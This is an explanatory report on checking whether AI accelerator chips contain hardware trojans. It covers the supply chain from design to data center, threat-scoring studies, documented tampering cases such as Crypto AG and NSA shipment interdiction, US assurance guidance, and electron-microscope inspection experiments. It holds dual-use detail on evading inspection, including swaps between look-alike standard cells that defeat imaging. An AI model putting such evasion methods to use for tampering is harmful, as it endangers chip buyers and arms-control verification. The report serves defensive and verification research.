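# Verifying that AI chips are what they claim to be, for security and for arms control

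## How does an AI chip get from design to data center, and who could alter it on the way?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's data center GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. An accelerator has billions of transistors, and its owner receives it in a closed package, mounted on a board inside a server. By then, companies in several countries have handled the design or the chip, and the owner cannot directly see which circuits it contains.

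The main worry is the hardware trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that makes it do something its designer or buyer did not intend. A trojan has a trigger, the event that sets it off, and a payload, the effect that follows. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) count removing or bypassing circuits as trojans, as well as adding them, in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency.

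Both chip buyers and rival states under a compute agreement want to check for such changes. A buyer, such as a cloud company or a defense ministry, fears that its supplier or someone further up the supply chain has altered the chips, and it needs to convince only itself that they are sound. A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits, counts or monitors the chips used for AI or the work done on them. Under it, one state, the Prover, has to show another, the Verifier, that it complies. The Verifier fears that the Prover has altered its chips to hide something, while the Prover fears that any equipment the Verifier brings in will spy on it.

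Chip engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a design does what its specification requires (design verification), while diplomats use it to mean parties to an agreement checking each other's compliance (treaty verification).

### From specification to layout

An accelerator begins as a specification written by the company that will own the design. The specification can run to thousands of pages, according to *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, CCC and SRC's report on a January 2013 workshop of chip and software experts. Its writers often leave it vague on security to avoid constraining the engineers early. A weakness written into the specification is especially troublesome because every later check would treat it as correct.

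Engineers then write the design as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data move between the chip's storage elements at each tick of its clock. But much of a modern chip consists of design blocks from other vendors, delivered as RTL, gates or finished geometry. A block can contain functions its buyer never ordered, and it may bring its own firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. CCC and SRC warn that the buyer generally cannot tell how thoroughly anyone has checked a block from a less well documented vendor. A dishonest employee or a corrupted design tool could also add something to the main code.

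Software next converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric plan of every shape on every layer, usually stored as a GDSII file. Some owners do this work themselves. Others send the RTL or the netlist to an external design house, which receives the whole design in a form it can still easily change. Design houses usually also add test circuits, which give access to the chip's internal state. Manufacturers often encrypt or destroy that access after testing because it would make secrets easy to extract.

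Inspectors often use the finished layout as the golden reference, a layout or chip that they assume to be genuine and compare others against. If someone inserted a trojan at the RTL stage, the reference contains it too, so comparing a chip against the reference won't reveal it.

### From foundry to data center

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry or a specialist firm turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates used to project each layer onto a silicon wafer. The foundry holds the entire layout, and it could add circuitry in unused space or change the electrical properties of existing transistors. Foundries also make innocent changes so that a design will print properly, usually in consultation with the designers but possibly without their knowledge. A mismatch between the designer's file and the silicon therefore doesn't prove tampering.

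Testers have the physical chips and a set of test inputs with the expected outputs. They would find it hard to add a circuit, but they can pass chips that should fail.

Someone must also load each chip's secret data, a step called provisioning. The most important secret is the key in the root of trust, the small part of the chip on which all its other security claims depend. The chip can use this key to sign an attestation, a statement about its identity and the software it is running. Whoever loads the key could keep a copy and use it to make another device pose as the chip, even if the chip itself had no physical flaws.

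The packaging plant combines the processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from a different manufacturer, in a single package. Sources disagree on whether a trojan can still enter at this stage. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) say it can enter only before packaging. Sisejkovic and colleagues also include components hidden in the package and the replacement of a whole device with an infected one. The disagreement is mostly about scope, since the NIST paper's case study covers only circuits inside the chip. The broader scope is more useful to anyone who must rely on the complete accelerator.

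Board and server makers come next. They could add a component or fit a counterfeit chip. Counterfeits include used chips sold as new, rejected chips that should have been scrapped, and extra chips that a foundry makes beyond the number ordered. CCC and SRC point out that these extra chips may be essentially identical to the originals. They might do a buyer little harm, but they are a problem for a treaty that relies on counting chips, because they work like the originals and are not recorded.

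The company that pays the designer is often not the one that will use the chip. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Along the way, distributors, resellers and freight companies hold the boxed hardware and could swap or divert it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, after which the chips went to China.

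Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chips can still be altered after they are installed in these companies' data centers. Firmware updates keep arriving, and CCC and SRC call firmware a particularly unprotected pathway, because it has wide, unchecked control of the hardware and is so obscure that reading its source code does not help much. The operator also has physical access to the machine for years. CNAS observes that designers of commercial security features do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access, which is what the Prover would be under a treaty.

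### Where the chain narrows

This long chain passes through very few companies at some points. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of data from the research group Epoch AI. These are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose sales. For most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end, though the Nvidia numbers are the most certain. By May 2026, the world's total stock of AI chips was equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

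The Taiwanese foundry TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is only a rough guide to its share of AI accelerators. TSMC also does advanced packaging, with a target capacity of 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. TSMC's manufacturing lead is under some pressure. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought devices of the newest generation, 2 nm, to market before TSMC did.

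Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (SamMobile, 2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung's high-bandwidth memory sales in the third quarter were $8.7 billion, compared with $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026).

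Foundries buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers from a single producer, the Dutch company ASML, according to *ASML's Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*, an investor note. ASML in turn has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. ASML matters more for counting chips than for checking whether they have been altered, because it sells the machines while the designs stay with the foundry and its customers.

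### Who is best placed to make a change

Sisejkovic and colleagues score each party with two formulas. The effort of inserting a trojan tailored to the design is *E* = κ/τ, and its potential impact is *I* = τ·δ. Here κ is how hard the design is to understand in the form the party holds, from 1 for RTL to 5 for a finished device. τ is 1 in a trusted environment and 2 in an untrusted one, where nobody is watching. δ is 2 if the party has direct access to the design and 1 if it doesn't.

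| Party and what it holds | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Design owner's employee, RTL | 1 | 2 |
| External design house, RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry, layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Packaging and assembly plant, chip | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment maker or reseller, finished device | 2.5 | 2 |

The scores are assigned ranks, not measurements, and they depend on whom one trusts. Sisejkovic and colleagues trust the design's owner, as a Western buyer of Nvidia chips might, but a Verifier could not trust the owner if the Prover's own industry designed the chips. With τ set to 2, the owner's employee gets the same scores as the external design house, an effort of 0.5 and an impact of 4.

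CCC and SRC also considered design more exposed than fabrication, reasoning that breaking into design files is easier than getting physical access to a factory. They thought tampering during fabrication was harder and less likely, and that testers were more likely to notice it. The German study treats the foundry as a more serious risk than they did, but it also finds that the easiest opportunity for a high-impact attack is at the RTL stage.

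### Testing for function and testing for absence

Companies spend heavily on answering the question CCC and SRC phrase as "Does the chip do what it was designed to do?" but little on answering "Does it do anything else?" Neglect only partly explains the difference.

To check that a chip does what its specification requires, engineers take each requirement, work out the right answers for some inputs, and compare them with the chip's outputs. The list of requirements is long but finite, whereas nobody has a list of everything a chip should not do. To rule out an extra function by testing, a tester would have to try every input in every internal state, because a trojan's author can choose any of them as the trigger. A circuit that takes in two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At a billion pairs a second, testing them all would take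 about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Even then, the test would miss triggers that depend on a sequence of inputs, and effects that never appear in the specified outputs, such as small changes in heat or power draw.

Formal methods use mathematical proof instead of trial and error to check all of a circuit's possible behaviors at once. CCC and SRC found that chip companies used them to show that later forms of a design correctly implement the RTL. Almost nobody used them to show that the RTL implements the specification, so a function hidden in the RTL would end up in the silicon. Software researchers could already prove that certain things never happen, such as secret data at one input reaching a given output, but someone has to think of the property and write it down first. Ten years after the workshop, Sisejkovic and colleagues still found no formal process for ensuring trustworthy hardware across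 the whole supply chain.

### When several parties work together

Rekhi and colleagues study collusion between people at different stages of a chip's life, whereas most research assumes a single dishonest party. They divide that life into eight stages (concept, design, integration of bought-in blocks, manufacturing, testing, provisioning, use and end of life) and rate from 0 to 10 how severe a threat becomes with such collusion.

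Rekhi and colleagues score the threat of trojans in the chip's own circuits by which parties are compromised. The score is 10 if the designer, integrator and manufacturer all are, 8 if only the manufacturer is honest, and 6 if only the designer is. The designer counts for more because a trojan is hardest to find when a rare input triggers it, and the designer knows which inputs are rare. A manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The scale is intended only as a ranking, so an 8 is worse than a 6, but the scores don't show by how much. Rekhi and colleagues add that testing needs protection no matter which other parties are honest, because a compromised test stage would let unchecked chips into the market.

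The ranking depends on the attacker's aim. In the second case study, the attacker wants to steal a design protected by a secret key, and the danger comes from someone who has both a manufacturer's experience and a user's working chip. Whoever loads the keys would not need to attack the chip, because they already have the key.

According to NIST, collusion raises the chance that a trojan will escape detection, because more parties insert more of them. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe colluders dividing up the work of a single attack. An insider at the company that owns the design reveals what the chip is for, the design house builds in the trojan, the packaging plant adds the part that receives the trigger, and an employee of the customer makes sure the chip goes into the right machine. An inspector at any one stage would find at most one piece of the attack. They suspect that such cooperation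 may be more likely than one party acting alone when the attack is targeted, but they leave its probability an open question.

The number of separate companies that would have to conspire gives a buyer some reassurance, but less than the length of the chain suggests. TSMC both manufactures and packages chips, and an accelerator's designer normally also issues its firmware, so one dishonest organization could cover several stages without an accomplice. This reassurance doesn't apply between rival states, because a government may be able to direct all the designers, factories and data centers on its territory at once. A Verifier examining the Prover's domestic chips would therefore have to start from the top of the NIST scale.

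## How real is the danger, and what do governments require?

The German and NIST scores rank what each party in the supply chain could do to a chip, but neither study tried to count how often anyone has done it. Intelligence services have altered electronic equipment, and criminals sell fake chips in large numbers, but the only publicly confirmed trojans inside chips are ones that researchers built.

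### Equipment that someone did alter

In the best documented case, the vendor itself sold weakened machines. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, according to Swissinfo. In 2020 the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) questioned 32 current and former federal employees and obtained the intelligence service's files. According to its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), American intelligence first used the company with its Swedish owner's agreement, and in 1970 the American and German services became its joint owners. The company exported "weak" machines, whose encryption an insider could break with realistic effort.

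The weakness was in the encryption method, so a customer who compared a machine with the vendor's design would have found that they matched. In 1994 and 1995, the Swiss federal police investigated the company's ownership but had to stop without an answer, even though Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had been getting reliable information about it since autumn 1993.

The exploding pagers of 2024 showed how far an attacker will go to become a target's supplier. On September 17, thousands of pagers carried by members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah blew up, and handheld radios blew up the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the operation. Reuters reported that the explosive was hidden in the battery packs, and that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport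 scanners on delivery without finding anything suspicious. No chip is known to have been altered, but the case shows that tampering can pass a buyer's inspection.

The evidence that the US National Security Agency (NSA) altered other companies' products in transit comes from its own staff. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article by an NSA manager for an internal newsletter, describes the method ("SIGINT" is signals intelligence). Staff redirected shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed beacons that would later contact the NSA, repackaged the devices and sent them on. One shipment was going to Syria's state telecommunications company. When a beacon contacted the NSA several months later, the agency found that it could also collect call records from the country's mobile network, which it had never penetrated before. The manager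 rated such operations among the unit's most productive.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald made the article public in May 2014, from documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In Greenwald's account, quoted in Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014), the agency resealed the boxes with a factory seal, so an intact seal would have been weak evidence that a box had not been opened. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) described more leaked documents, suggesting that clandestine agents in the field might also do this work.

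The newsletter article is strong evidence that interception happened, because the NSA was describing its own work to its own staff. It is weaker evidence about the method, because it does not specify whether the beacons were hardware or software. Greenwald's best-known claim is about altered firmware in Cisco routers. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), a paper on tampering with a high-security USB drive, calls the technical details of the alleged state operations "very much unclear".

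Counterfeit chips are by far the most common problem. In 2012, the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported finding about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defense supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. Most were old or inferior chips with new markings, sold to make money and not designed to spy. They still bear on the risk of trojans, because a supply chain that lets in a million crude fakes would probably also let in a few carefully made ones that contain trojans.

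### Claims that remain disputed

In 2012 two British researchers, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods, announced that they had found a backdoor in a chip used by the military. The chip, from the US company Actel, was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. The backdoor was an undocumented way into the chip's protected contents, and the researchers argued that Actel had put it there deliberately. Microsemi, which by then owned Actel, replied that it had not designed in any feature to bypass the customer's security. It said the access was part of an internal test facility that it disabled in every chip it shipped.

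The argument is mainly about intent. An attacker who learns to use a chip's ordinary test circuits gains much the same power as one who planted a trojan. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on defeating trojan detectors, lists the Actel case among its examples but puts "backdoor" in quotation marks.

Bloomberg Businessweek made a much larger claim in October 2018. It reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's statements, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a second one in 2021.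 Nobody has produced an altered board for independent experts to examine.

Researchers have treated this claim inconsistently. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) mentions the skepticism and adds that others have shown such an attack is possible. Another survey from the same month, *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), presents the added microchips as an established discovery. It also discusses Israel's 2007 air raid on a nuclear site in Syria, which Syrian radar failed to stop. One writer suspected a hidden "kill switch" in the radar's commercial microprocessor, but no government has released details that would confirm it. A count of cases in the technical literature will therefore include some that nobody has proved.

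### No confirmed trojan inside a chip

In January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote that hardware trojans "have not been reported in the wild". Later publications give little reason to revise that. The examples of trojan insertion that Rekhi and colleagues cited in their 2025 study came from three research groups that had inserted the trojans themselves. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, keeps a catalog of attack types. Its entry for a custom chip with hidden functions, *ASIC With Malicious Functionality*, rates the likelihood of attack as low and the typical severity as high.

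The record may be empty because attackers rarely bother with chips when tampering with firmware, software or intercepted parcels is cheaper. Alternatively, trojans may exist that nobody has found or that their finders have kept secret. This second explanation is hard to dismiss, since few buyers look inside their chips and intelligence services seldom publish what they find. Crypto AG's secret owners held the company for decades before the full story came out. Known cases show that some states will sabotage equipment when the target is worth it, but they do not give a usable probability that any particular batch of chips contains a trojan.

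Laboratory work has shown that such attacks are feasible. According to *ATTRITION*, researchers have put a trojan into fabricated chips and used it to gain privileges that the user should not have had. Others designed a trojan that would weaken the random-number generator, which encryption depends on, in a generation of Intel processors. These were the researchers' own designs, and Intel's products did not contain them.

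More recent experiments suggest that a careful trojan could also survive inspection. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied electron-microscope images of four chips made at process nodes from 90 nm to 28 nm. Most digital circuits are built from small ready-made blocks called standard cells. At all four nodes, the researchers found cells that performed different functions but looked the same in the images, and the problem was worst at 28 nm, the most advanced node. They then used such cells to design a backdoor for an open-source processor. In their attack model, one person at the factory with access to the design files could make the change alone. This makes tampering at the foundry look easier than the 2013 workshop assumed.

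The result applies to only one set of images, and more expensive microscopy might tell some of the cells apart. A designer can also list the look-alike cells in advance and avoid them.

Developers of software that searches for trojans in a netlist have no trojans from real attacks to test it on, so they use small circuits with trojans inserted by hand. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, automatically generated trojan-like patterns in designs closer to commercial size. Leading detectors based on machine learning failed to find them. The test shows that good scores on small circuits don't carry over to large chips, but because the patterns were harmless imitations, it doesn't show how the detectors would do against a real attacker's trojans.

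### Grading chips by the harm they could do

The Pentagon has responded by asking first how much damage a bad chip could cause. According to National Cryptologic Foundation slides, the Pentagon's program stems from the 2019 defense authorization act, which required standards for hardware assurance, meaning evidence-based confidence that a chip contains nothing unexpected. The NSA and the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a Pentagon body, then defined three levels of assurance in the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022).

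Level 1 is for systems whose failure would meaningfully reduce the government's capability but leave essential military operations available. Level 2 is for systems whose failure would have grave consequences and might degrade essential operations, though backups could take over. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could threaten the government's existence or spread through many defense systems at once.

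A program office sets the level for the whole system and then decides how critical each component is. A less critical component can drop to a lower level, but only if compromising it would not give an attacker a way into something more important. The NSA's example is a simple part that distributes power, which handles nothing secret but could be catastrophic if sabotaged. A networked component also must not have a lower level than any component that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it. AI accelerators in a data center exchange data constantly over fast links, so under this rule one highly critical accelerator could raise the required level for many of its neighbors.

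The level determines which attacks the program must guard against. The NSA rates each attack on five factors. Access, technology and investment measure what the attacker needs, while the value of the attack's effect and its targetability measure how useful it is to the attacker.

| Factor | Level 1 | Added at level 2 | Added at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the supply chain | One available point, such as a network connected to the internet | One difficult point, such as an isolated network, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
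| Technology | Public tools and published research | Methods shown to be practical but not yet sold as tools | Methods that someone could feasibly develop |
| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national program |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | Attacker controls the target and the timing | Works on some systems, which the attacker cannot choose | Hard to aim or predict |

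The requirements are cumulative, so a level 3 program must also meet those of levels 1 and 2. Level 1 covers the attacks that the NSA considers most likely because they cost little and achieve a lot. The assumed attacker is a state even at level 1, and the levels differ mostly in how much effort it is willing to make.

Under some of the definitions, a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain counts as an "available" point of access, and so does even a single American without a security clearance. For a US defense program, TSMC would count, as would many of the other companies that handle an accelerator.

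### The August 2026 reports

The NSA published practical guides for FPGAs first, covering all three levels by June 2023. On August 25, 2026, it released its first two guides for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a particular use. One is a catalog that sorts threats into 18 categories, including corrupted design requirements, IT systems, design software and purchased design blocks, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other recommends practices for level 1. It is the first of three planned reports that will apply the five factors to the threats in the catalog (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*).

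The catalog covers threats from writing the requirements to delivering the packaged chip and its user documentation, according to Rambus, which sells security circuits to chip designers. Program offices must work out which threats apply to them and can then choose among several protections for each. They have to consider who can change a design file, how outside blocks enter the design, and what tests a file must pass before the next team accepts it.

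This guidance fits AI accelerators badly. The reports mainly address single-chip packages. Packages with several chips, such as an accelerator with its stacks of memory, fall outside their primary scope, though parts of the advice may still apply. The reports also exclude firmware, despite the 2013 workshop's warning about it. They generally leave confidentiality to other security rules, but a cloud company may fear a leak of its customers' data more than a breakdown.

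Most buyers also purchase accelerators as finished commercial products and have no say in their design, while many of the recommended practices are open only to whoever commissions the chip. In 2022 the NSA listed guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts among those available or anticipated, but its list of published reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes none for such parts and none for ASICs at levels 2 and 3.

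Standards for civilian buyers are at an earlier stage. At a NIST workshop in January 2026, participants from industry, universities and government named priorities including tiered assurance, guidance for AI hardware, and security requirements in purchasing contracts. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists these as non-binding recommendations.

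### Choosing the supplier instead of checking the chip

Governments also try to avoid the problem by controlling who makes their chips. The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits "trusted" suppliers for design, fabrication, packaging and testing, with requirements for their staff, buildings and computer systems. Accreditation is a judgment about the supplier and doesn't require anyone to open a chip. According to US defense slides from a 2018 conference of the industry association NDIA, chips unique to the Defense Department must come from such suppliers. As worded, the rule doesn't cover commercial accelerators that anyone can buy.

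Programs can request a waiver, and the NSA's new guidance accepts that a trusted supplier may not always be available. According to Rambus, the NSA wants programs to add their own checks for any stages not done by accredited suppliers. A trusted supplier's factories can also change owners. IBM was for years the Pentagon's only trusted source of leading-edge chips, and in 2015 it transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

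Procurement bans instead name suppliers to avoid. Section 5949 of the US defense authorization act passed in December 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. The ban takes effect in December 2027, which gives contractors five years from the law's passage to find out whose chips are in their products.

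China has taken similar steps. In May 2023 it banned the US memory maker Micron from important infrastructure, citing serious cybersecurity problems, but its regulator published no technical evidence (the decision is cited in SEMI's *Securing the Chip Design Flow to Tackle Cyber Threats*). Chinese officials later questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. A few months after that, in November 2025, Reuters reported that China had told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips.

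Much of the appeal of a ban is that it is quick and avoids the difficult work of inspection. Because a government can ban chips without inspecting them, a ban is poor evidence that they are unsafe. Both governments also want to build up their own chip industries, and a security ban helps with that whether or not anyone has tampered with the chips. A country without a competitive chip industry can only choose which foreign supplier to depend on.

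Crypto AG's customers made such a choice, and many were reassured because the company was Swiss. The Swiss government also bought from Crypto AG, and the GPDel believes that it never received a weak machine. Swiss officials could examine the devices they bought and even influence their design. The delegation considers this important and thinks it is possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland. It therefore concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers.

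## Can a chip be checked by taking it apart and photographing it?

A buyer who distrusts the factory can open some of the delivered chips, photograph their circuits under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design layout. On older chips, this can find a handful of changed cells among hundreds of thousands. But the inspection destroys the chip, and very little published research covers process nodes as advanced as those of current AI accelerators.

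### From package to picture

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, describes the usual steps. Technicians first remove the package. Acid dissolves plastic packages, while those with several chips under one metal lid need milling. Technicians often cut through one sample to learn each layer's material and thickness, so even the preparation can destroy a chip.

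Technicians can then approach the circuit from either side. A chip's transistors lie at the bottom, on the silicon, and a stack of metal layers above connects them. Working from the front, technicians strip the metal layers one at a time with chemicals, polishing or ion beams, and photograph each layer before removing it. They have to keep the surface flat and stop each time before they damage the next layer. Working from the back, they remove silicon until the undersides of the transistors show. This takes fewer steps and shows the layer that contains the standard cells, but not the wiring above it.

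A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the chip's surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point. It shows features far too small for an ordinary microscope, but each picture covers only a tiny area. Technicians therefore take thousands of overlapping pictures, which software stitches together by matching the overlaps.

An inspector who has the layout can compare it directly with the stitched picture. Without it, the inspector has to photograph every layer, identify each gate and wire, and rebuild the netlist. That is much more work, and someone must then figure out what the recovered circuit does.

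### The Bochum experiment

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few public tests of the whole comparison between layout and silicon. The team used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Moos had designed them during his doctoral research at Ruhr University Bochum, so the team had both the layouts and the chips.

The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips. Instead, Moos edited the layouts so that they no longer matched the chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. As the "red team", Moos changed ten cells at random positions in each layout, for a total of 40 out of 3,410,580 cells, or about 0.001%. Six of the ten changes swapped one working cell for another of the same size. The other four imitated added circuitry by showing a filler cell, which has no logic and only fills a gap, where the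 chip had a working cell. The "blue team" then had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

Changing the drawing instead of the chip is a reasonable shortcut for swapped cells, because the mismatch is the same either way. But the changes did not form working trojans, and because they were random, they were probably easier to find than changes made by an attacker who picked the cells that are hardest to tell apart.

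The blue team milled the package open, etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the cells. Software then aligned the stitched picture with the layout, accounting for the mirror-image view from behind and a slight distortion from the stitching. It cut out the picture of each cell. Where the layout showed filler, it looked for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in working cells. Everywhere else, it compared the cell with a reference picture of the same cell type from the same chip. If many types looked alike, it compared only the pattern of vias.

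| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
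| Comparison time (hours) | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. An analyst could check 517 flagged cells by eye, so the false alarms were only a nuisance at this scale.

The team attributed the misses mainly to image quality. At 28 nm, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells, and dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips. The researchers expected better results from a microscope designed for chips, a clean room and machine learning. They also suggested that newer cell libraries, the sets of standard cells available to designers, are larger and so contain more cells that look alike.

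### Poor pictures or similar cells?

Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to tell these explanations apart. Their software lines up 50 examples of each cell type and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, which removes much of the noise. It then checks whether each cell on the chip fits some other type better than the one named in the layout.

Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells this way, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

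So better software could have caught the three misses without new pictures. But it might still miss a careful attacker who replaces cells with similar-looking ones. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the most similar cell types, their software missed most or all of the swaps for the closest pairs at 90, 40 and 28 nm. They had already averaged out most of the noise, so they concluded that the similarity came from the cells themselves and that a sharper picture of the same kind would not solve the problem. Their backdoor design required only two or three swaps.

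The designer can fix this by barring some cell types. Barring nine from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and had a similarly tiny effect on speed and power use. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but the design would no longer contain a look-alike for it to replace. A buyer of finished accelerators cannot choose which cells the design uses. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike at smaller nodes, though much of their evidence for the trend comes from a single 28 nm library.

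### How long it takes

In 2018, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues at the University of Florida described a faster inspection method, called Trojan Scanner, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*. They thinned a smart card chip from the back until only one or two micrometers of silicon remained. They estimated that rebuilding a full netlist takes months and 50 to 100 sample chips, while their method takes hours and one sample.

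The group did not have the chip's layout, so they used a high-quality picture as the reference instead. They edited changes into other pictures, some taken faster and with more noise, and had software flag areas that differed in brightness, contrast or structure. The software found the changes, but raised more false alarms in the noisier pictures. This test was easier than the one in Bochum because the software compared photographs with each other rather than with a layout.

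The Florida group's main contribution is measuring the trade-off between speed and detail. Asadi's *Trojan Scanner* lists imaging times from one second to almost 31 days for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimeters. The one-second picture covers the whole chip in a single frame and is far too coarse to show a changed cell. The slowest scan divides the chip into frames 20 micrometers wide, with about 10 nanometers to a pixel, and holds the beam on each pixel for 100 microseconds to reduce noise. At the same resolution but with one microsecond per pixel, the scan takes a little over nine hours.

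A later version of Trojan Scanner compares the picture with the layout itself. It converts the outline of each cell into a set of numbers, then uses a machine-learning model trained on many variations of each cell to check whether the picture matches the layout. In Asadi's demonstration, it found three modified cells and one added cell.

AI accelerators are far larger than any of these chips. The Bochum team took about 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimeter of a 28 nm chip. A large accelerator die, the piece of silicon inside the package, covers around 800 square millimeters. At that rate, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to photograph a single layer.

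Accelerators also have smaller features, which require finer pictures. At one nanometer and two microseconds per pixel, a square millimeter takes 23 days to photograph and the whole die about 50 years. Inspectors could divide the work among many microscopes. They could also photograph only the most sensitive parts of the chip, but an attacker could then hide a change in the rest.

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of cells on the chip. At the Bochum team's false-alarm rate for 28 nm, checking a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 of them, too many for a few analysts to review by eye.

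### Newer nodes and machine learning

Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips at nodes of 22 nm or below, which is about where manufacturers replaced flat transistors with fin-shaped ones. None of the papers covered the next design, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, although such chips have been in production since around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that current nodes "cannot be properly verified".

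That finding covers only public research. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and most practical use is in national security and supply-chain checks, where laboratories have little reason to publish. Some may be able to inspect newer chips, but outsiders cannot tell how reliably. Even the public results are hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, largely because just 30 came with published tools or data.

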